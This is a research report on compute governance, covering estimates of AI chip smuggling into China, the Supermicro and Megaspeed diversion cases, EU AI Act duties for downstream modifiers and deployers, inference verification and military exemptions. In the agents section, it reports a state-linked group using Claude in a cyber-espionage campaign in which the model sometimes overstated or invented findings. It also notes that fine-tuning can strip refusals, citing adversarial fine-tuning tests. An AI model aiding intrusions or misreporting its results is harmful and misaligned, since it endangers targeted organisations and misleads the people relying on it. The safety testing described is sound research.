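Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate equals roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, about as much as xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, most of China's compute would be smuggled. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

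Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling to China in two ways, once from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and once from chips reaching buyers in China.

To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI listed cases from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, excluding failed attempts. The alleged or missing chips came to about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undiscovered smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

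The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. These figures come largely from reporters who had contacted sellers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US had banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. The resulting median estimate was 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

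To combine the two estimates, Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain input and averaged the two totals, giving more weight to the diversion total. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging draws from them pushes the median up.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Journalists supplied much of the evidence for both, and some of the servers they saw on sale in China in 2025 may be the ones prosecutors later described in an indictment. This overlap makes the agreement between the estimates weaker evidence that they are accurate, but it does not inflate the total, because Epoch AI averaged the estimates rather than adding them.

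### Why the detection rate matters so much

The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a 90% range of 10 to 80% (a note to the study gives 10 to 60%). In a simplified calculation, if 530,000 H100-equivalents were diverted and a quarter of them came to light, then about 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. With that number held fixed, the total would be about 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 160,000 at 80%.

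| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Uncertainty in the detection rate alone therefore accounts for most of the width of the interval for diversion. By comparison, Epoch AI's general discount for inaccurate reports ranges from 61 to 94%, which changes the total by a factor of about 1.5.

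Nobody has measured the detection rate for diverted chips. Epoch AI based its guess partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier deals. This reasoning is reasonable for large companies that keep accounts and place orders for years, but less so for a dealer who sells a few dozen chips for cash.

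The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. Without the Supermicro case, which prosecutors made public in March 2026, the total would be half as large. Inspectors under a compute agreement could likewise know of only a modest number of diverted chips until one investigation doubled it.

### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade records

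Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is close, at 169,000 chips, but Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the CNAS work. The two estimates differ more in H100-equivalents (159,000 for Epoch AI, 103,000 for CNAS) because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were H100s or H200s and fewer were older A100s.

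In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers making a concerted effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high. The designers of a compute agreement would have to predict evasion before it began, and could easily be as far off.

China's total compute is also uncertain, which makes the smuggled share harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two separate analyses that both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's estimate that "roughly a third" of China's compute was smuggled implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's analysts would be shocked if their number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude, and they attribute most of the uncertainty to smuggling and remote access.

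Customs records provide a check that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors, because two countries normally record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling. At about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the price in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

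The trade gap is weaker evidence than an indictment, however. The server category includes machines without AI chips, and customs offices may value goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from. The 180,000 chips also can't be added to those in the known cases, because many may be counted in both.

Authorities stop very little of this trade in transit. Malaysian customs have linked one network to at least five cases and more than $25 million of seized goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion, although the known seizures came later, in 2026. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade data for 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. A detection rate of 25% therefore means that someone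 eventually learns of a quarter of the smuggled chips, usually long after they have arrived.

### Supermicro: a buyer that allegedly passed its servers on

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert its machines to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and presented itself as their end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of them went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the buyer accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue in those two years.

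Supermicro needed a licence for any sale to China, so it had to know who its customers were. Its compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and audited the buyer, and the Commerce Department carried out its own check in December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that two of the defendants, a co-founder and a manager in Taiwan, worked to get the holds lifted, and that the group deceived both the auditors and the government. If so, Supermicro's sales records were correct up to delivery, but the buyer's records falsely placed servers in Southeast Asia that were already in China.

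One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The manager is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. Singapore is also investigating the company and complained in November that its cooperation had been limited, which Supermicro disputes (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

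It is still unclear who ended up with the servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, reports have identified the buyer as a Thai company and Alibaba as a recipient, but Alibaba denies receiving them.

### Megaspeed: an owner with fewer chips than it imported

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips. It began as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's own count of the machines at Megaspeed's sites came to about 86,000 chips, according to reporting by Bloomberg that Epoch AI quotes. This is an inventory balance for a single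 firm:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

More than a third of the imports are therefore unexplained. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips, most of which seem to be newer models than the H100, have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. But its simulation includes the possibility that none of them went to China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or with a lawful buyer.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the authorities had disclosed no charges by 16 November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*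 reports that Megaspeed says it complies with the rules and has hired outside lawyers to investigate the allegations.

Each firm in the two cases had different duties and could see a different part of the chain.

| Firm | Main duty under US export rules | What it could know |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Make no unlicensed sale to China and heed warning signs about buyers | First buyers, and machines at sites it visited |
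| Supermicro | The same | Its sales, and whatever its audits found |
| Supermicro's buyer in Southeast Asia | Send nothing to China without a licence and name the true end user | Where the servers went |
| Megaspeed | Send nothing to China without a licence | Where its chips were and who rented them |
| Brokers | Take no part in an unlicensed export | The customers in China |
| Final holder in China | None that China enforces | Where the chips are now |

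The firms that knew most about where the chips were had the most to lose by revealing it, and the American companies knew less the further the chips travelled. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law gives exporters a reason not to find out more, because breaking the rules is a crime only if done wilfully. The US government could not easily make up for the companies' ignorance, since it had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald and Fist wrote.

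### How large a gap would be normal

If an agreement had required every owner to declare its chips on 31 December 2025, much of the shortfall in the declarations would have come from delays in registering purchases rather than from smuggling. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies bought about 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, which implies that about 4.5 million were sold in the last quarter, or 1.5 million a month. If owners took a month to register a purchase, the declarations would have omitted about 1.5 million H100-equivalents even if every owner was honest.

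Diversion at Epoch AI's median rate would add another 660,000 if nobody declared the smuggled chips. The total gap would then be

1.5 + 0.66 ≈ 2.2 million

or about 11% of the stock. Over Epoch AI's whole interval for smuggling, it would be between 9 and 16%. A first inventory that came up a tenth short would therefore be no reason for alarm, even before allowing for errors in the production figures.

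Inspectors could distinguish diverted chips from those registered late by tracking each month's production by serial number, since late registrations appear in the next declaration. If chips that left the factory in March were still undeclared in December, delay would be an unlikely explanation. If an agreement lost chips at the same rate as the export controls have, between 1.5 and 8% of the stock would remain undeclared after this check.

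Places differ widely from this average. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares held at the end of 2025, the rest of the world had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Since the known diversion cases mostly ran through third countries, 660,000 diverted chips would be 15 to 18% of the compute shipped to those countries, depending on where the customs records place the smuggled chips. A 15% gap would therefore be roughly what past experience suggests for a transit hub, though it would be very surprising in Texas.

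Diversion may also leave no gap between production and declarations, because a front company can keep declaring chips that it has already passed on. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly kept such records. Megaspeed's shortfall emerged only because someone compared its imports with the machines at its sites. A declaration scheme therefore needs to check declarations against the machines at each site as well as against factory output, and inspectors need to confirm that the machines they count work.

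### Why a gap does not identify the holder

Subtraction shows how many chips are missing, but not who has them. Epoch AI's list of cases ranges from a college student with six chips to the Supermicro case, with roughly 80,000. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If each buyer had 250 H100-equivalents, 660,000 would be spread among about 2,600 buyers. The same number could fill a few very large data centres. The number missing would be the same in both cases, though a government worried about a secret training run would view them very differently.

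Some holders are universities and research institutes rather than AI companies or obvious state projects. C4ADS found that those in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, most of them for institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry.

If a rival state discovered a shortfall, it might suspect a government programme, and the accused government might truthfully say it did not know who had the chips. Finding out who had them would take sales records, site visits and interviews. American investigators had all three for Megaspeed by the summer of 2025, but well over a year later they had still not said publicly where the missing chips were.

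## Companies that adapt, host or deploy models made by others

A company that can download a capable model or rent access to one doesn't need smuggled chips to get it. Most rules for frontier AI take effect when a developer passes a compute threshold during training. After training, the model is a file of parameters. Copying the file takes almost no computation. Running it, which is called inference, can take a great deal, but none of that adds to the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of their compute thresholds attaches a duty to inference.

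The EU has the most detailed rules for models after they are trained. Its AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

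These duties continue after training, for as long as the model is available. But they apply only to the original provider, who cannot see what others do with the model once they have downloaded it. Downstream actors (anyone who adapts, hosts or deploys the model) have duties only if another rule creates them.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often on a small set of examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that is

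16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1,560 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

A common approximation for the original training compute is six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of text). With about 33 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, this gives roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning therefore took about three millionths as much compute.

The model solved 8 of 30 mathematics competition problems before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, or 17 when made to think for longer. Thirty problems are a small sample, and much of the ability was probably already in the model and only needed the right examples to bring it out. Even so, the whole job fitted on the largest cluster that an owner could leave unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

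Larger gains can take more computing. DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards the successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the 2.8 million that V3 had needed. The model's score on the same competition rose from 39% to 80%. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, those hours come to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 for further training. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than that, so the true figure may have been close to the limit.

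DeepSeek was adapting its own model. If an outsider had done the same work, the EU would probably not have treated it as a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

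Two hypothetical companies show how the rule works. Both adapt gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

- The first company trains the model further on 300 H100s for 90 days. At 40% of peak speed it uses about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18% of the original compute. It does not become a provider and has no duties for the model.
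- The second uses 800 H100s for the same time, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 49% of the original, so it becomes a provider. It must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. If it releases the result under a free and open-source licence, it can skip the documentation.

Even the second company has no systemic-risk duties, because the combined total of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP is below 10^25. It also doesn't have to declare its chips. Under the draft treaty, both runs would be illegal because they are 9 and 25 times the limit.

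The two rules differ more as models grow, because the EU's line is relative and the draft's is absolute.

| Compute used to train the original model | EU line for a modifier | Draft treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP (gpt-oss-120B) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^23 |

In the last row, a modifier could use three times the compute at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk and still not count as a provider. The European Commission defends the relative threshold by arguing that the same change, made with the same data, takes more compute on a larger model. That is a good reason not to penalise people who work with large models, but the threshold also gives the most capable models the highest exemption.

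Under the rule, modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it face a fixed limit. For a systemic-risk model, that limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a company that can estimate this gets a limit of about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as high as the limit for a company that can't.

Successive modifications are another weak point. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, they nearly double the total without any of them reaching the one-third threshold. The Commission could still intervene, because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. But it would first have to learn of the chain, and none of the three companies would have had to report its part.

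### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be a new model or an existing one, as in *s1*. DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the competition problems, against 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore transfer much of an expensive model's ability to a cheap one, though this experiment did not show the student overtaking its teacher.

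In the EU, the developer of a new student model normally becomes a provider if the student's own training exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. When deciding whether the student passes 10^25 FLOP, it does count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, including any the developer discarded, but only if those outputs are not publicly accessible.

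Suppose a student model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 300 billion. Training the student takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing the data takes another 6 × 10^24. If the developer keeps the data private, both amounts count, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is enough for the law to presume systemic risk. Publishing the data cuts the total to 6 × 10^24 and removes the presumption, although the model is the same. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data.

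Under the draft treaty, a model distilled from an existing one would face the same thresholds as any other new model. A developer could therefore distil a model without seeking permission if the training took less than 10^22 FLOP, unless the work fell under the draft's separate limits on research.

### Hosting an open-weight model

A host needs no training compute. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the owner of one H100 can run a model whose training would have exceeded the draft treaty's ceiling. Hosting gives more people access to the model without making it more capable, and the host can remove any monitoring the developer would have applied.

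EU law mostly places responsibility for a model on its developer rather than its host. If a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the European Commission treats the developer, not the repository, as the provider. A cloud company that later offers the same model to customers is not the first to put it on the EU market, so it doesn't become the provider either.

If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead. Without this rule, models whose developers want to avoid the Act could easily reach Europe through other companies' products.

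Developers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level have lighter duties. They need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but no one can learn from these who is running the model or on how many chips.

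### Building agents on a rented model

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can work through a task in many steps. The builder writes software around the model and usually trains nothing, so its compute counts as zero under a training threshold.

An actor can gain considerable ability by deploying someone else's model, without training one itself. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, describes a group that built an attack system around Claude. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, although Claude sometimes overstated or invented findings. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, but no model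 provider would have been able to monitor the group if it had run an open-weight model on its own chips.

Under the AI Act, a business that builds and sells an agent based on someone else's model is the provider of an AI system, while a business that uses the agent in its work is a deployer. Their main duties concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, keep the system's logs and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties protect the people the system affects, but they don't require anyone to measure compute. Most agents that write software or do research also fall outside the high-risk list.

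Even those duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the model duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms.

| EU duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Providers of general-purpose models | In force; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
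| Systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most capable models | In force, with the same transition for older models |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers of AI systems | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | Some providers and deployers | Mostly in force since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
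| High-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and test models itself, which makes the EU's model rules a real verification duty. The rules do not include an inventory of chips.

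The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office inspect the premises and records of companies that offer AI systems based on their own group's models. An independent company that deploys another firm's model generally remains under national supervision.

### Running many copies at once

A cluster that has trained a model can run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running the model takes about two, so the same chips can in principle process three times as many tokens in the same period. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, its cluster could process 45 trillion, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 115,000 copies running continuously. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, but even at a tenth of the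 efficiency the cluster could run more than 11,000 copies.

Running more copies of a model can increase capability as well as the amount of work done. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several others scored 90% higher than a single agent on an internal test of research tasks. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The test favoured work that divides easily, so the gain would be smaller for tasks in which each step depends on the last.

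A developer can also use extra inference on one difficult question, by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that uses heavy inference. That would bring a model at California's threshold down to the draft treaty's ceiling. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the real reduction surely varies by task. A reduction this large is more plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than for work whose quality is hard to judge.

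No duty in the EU begins at a certain number of copies of a model. The closest rule lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its reach, and the Act treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of that reach. But the resulting duties again fall on the model's provider. The draft treaty permits inference on existing models, so it would not limit the number of copies either.

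### What inspectors could check about inference

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. Cloud companies count the tokens in each request to bill for them. They also identify account holders, record the region that handled a request, limit how fast a customer can use a model, and can cut a customer off.

The evidence is mostly product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which shows that a feature exists but not that it would detect cheating. A second person independently rated 7 of the 20 mechanisms, giving the same rating for 5 and a rating one step more cautious for the other 2.

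Methods that would convince a suspicious outsider are further away. Secure hardware can attest that a particular model produced a particular answer, and Ansari expects this to be feasible for inference services within two or three years. Mathematical proofs of the same thing that don't reveal the model need perhaps five to ten years of research. Measuring the energy each request uses is still speculative as a regulatory tool.

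Most of the available tools also depend on an honest host. A token counter works well for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the company runs the counter and the customers can't alter it. But in a compute agreement the host may be the suspect, and it could edit its own records. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself, which is the actor a rival government would worry about. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals built into a model, though not the controls that a platform applies from outside.

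*Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that the host may be lying. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use external devices that would either intercept the data passing between chips or measure signals such as power use. The last three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the results and the total computation match.

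Re-running inference is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different machines. Unless the operators control for this, a mismatch may not indicate a violation. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and they acknowledge that many of the devices have not yet been built or properly tested. The layers that depend on people could begin sooner, but they work only if someone discloses what they know.

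Their scheme also covers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months. They chose this limit partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. The scheme would cover a large commercial inference service but not someone who runs a downloaded model on a few dozen chips of their own.

### Whether deployers are worth verifying

Many regulators and researchers would concentrate on frontier training and leave most downstream companies alone. There are many deployers, each has little compute, and what they can do depends heavily on the models a few developers release. The one-third rule reflects this view. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and says it may change its approach as companies spend more on them.

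The EU AI Office already struggles to supervise model developers, so it could not also check thousands of companies that adapt their models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The number of models to supervise is also growing. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

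An experiment at OpenAI gives this side some support. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level. OpenAI had an interest in the answer because it was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, and the result covers only one model and the methods of 2025. But the experiment directly tested how far a well-equipped modifier could get, and the original model still limited what fine-tuning could achieve.

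The opposing view is that published weights and heavy inference shift the danger to those who adapt or run existing models. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models make control through a few large computing companies partly obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a smaller model and heavy inference. The *s1* and DeepSeek results support the claim about fine-tuning, since both showed large gains from a small fraction of the original compute. But those gains were in mathematics and similar skills, and they don't establish that fine-tuning with as little compute would make a harmless model dangerous.

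The first side has the better case for rented models. Anyone using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models at scale leaves records with the developer, and usually with a large cloud company too, because both developers mostly rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). An agreement could reach thousands of deployers through a few dozen hosts, as long as the hosts were honest or inspectors could check them.

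A ceiling on training can prevent stronger open-weight models from being trained and published, but it cannot recall models already released. Anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B could keep running it after the draft treaty came into force.

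## Military and other government compute that parties exempt

The governments that negotiate a compute agreement also use compute for intelligence analysis, weapons design and military planning. They may want to exempt this work because inspectors from a rival state could learn military secrets, or because they want to keep a programme that the agreement would forbid. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive a government has, because it would ask for the same exemption in either case.

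### Exemptions in existing AI law

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely. Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A similar research exemption would defeat a compute agreement, because every training run is work on a system that is not yet available for use.

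In the explanatory report to the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that the security exemption covers work by any kind of entity, so a private contractor can benefit from it. A dual-use system, with both security and civilian purposes, stays within the treaty for its civilian purposes. The drafters copied the wording on defence from the founding statute of the Council of Europe, which keeps the organisation out of defence matters generally.

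Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU text on EU Monitor confirms that this exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the work, and notes that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state.

Both laws define their exemptions by purpose, which would work badly for compute. Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so an inspector could confirm that a cluster qualified only by examining the work that the exemption protects. In practice, each state would decide for itself which of its clusters were exempt.

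Pledges about military AI don't make up for exempting military compute from verification. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of a US-China understanding on human control. His account includes no means of checking compliance, and neither government has announced one. Earlier in 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Asia Financial reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The declaration is not binding, and signatories promise to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security". The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

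A rule on human control would be hard to verify even if both governments wanted to. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that five years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable but would achieve only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. Checks are therefore more promising at military data centres than on the weapons that depend on them.

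### Why states refuse inspections that would help them

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why rivals so often pay for an arms race that both would rather avoid. Fear of cheating, the usual answer, doesn't explain why a state refuses inspections that could dispel its rival's fear.

Their model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. A deal saves both of them the cost of arming or war, and the monitoring state can offer part of this saving as a reward for compliance. The other state will comply only if the reward it expects to lose by cheating is at least as large as what it expects to gain. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is

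[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret arms project succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitor detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the deal, G is the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught, and k is the cost of the project.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If p is 0.1, the deal holds as long as d is at least one third. If the project could move twice as fast, raising p to 0.2, and nothing else changed, d would have to be at least 88%. Chips allow fast cheating, because a cluster that serves customers today can start a forbidden run tomorrow, so they need close monitoring.

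Inspectors who check a military base for cheating also see how well it is defended, what else it holds and where an attack would do most damage. Beyond a certain level of access, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to give that much access. If proving compliance takes more access than is safe to give, no deal is possible, even if both states intend to comply. If monitoring revealed only cheating, a state could always give enough access for a deal, however tempting the weapons were.

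After the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction then helped to convince Washington that Iraq was hiding weapons. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because it did not want France to find out how low its stocks of war material had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

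Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the years between the world wars and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races but not how much of the arms racing this problem caused, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Still, the British and Iraqi cases are good evidence that a state with no forbidden weapons can have strong reasons to keep inspectors out.

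### One data centre, three customers

A hypothetical data centre has 20,000 H100s. A chatbot company rents 12,000, a research laboratory rents 5,000 and an intelligence agency rents 3,000. The state has accepted the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and wants to prove that no tenant has exceeded it. The article in War on the Rocks lists the kinds of information an inspector might request, and each could reveal more than whether the tenants complied.

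| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The largest run the site could carry out | How much compute the state could mobilise |
| Connections between chips | Whether they could all work on one run | Weak points for an attacker |
| Utilisation over time | Whether a long, steady run took place | When the agency is busiest, for example before a military operation |
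| Network traffic | Whether the chips trained together | Which outside offices use the site |
| The workload itself | Whether it was training, and how large | The agency's methods and the laboratory's trade secrets |

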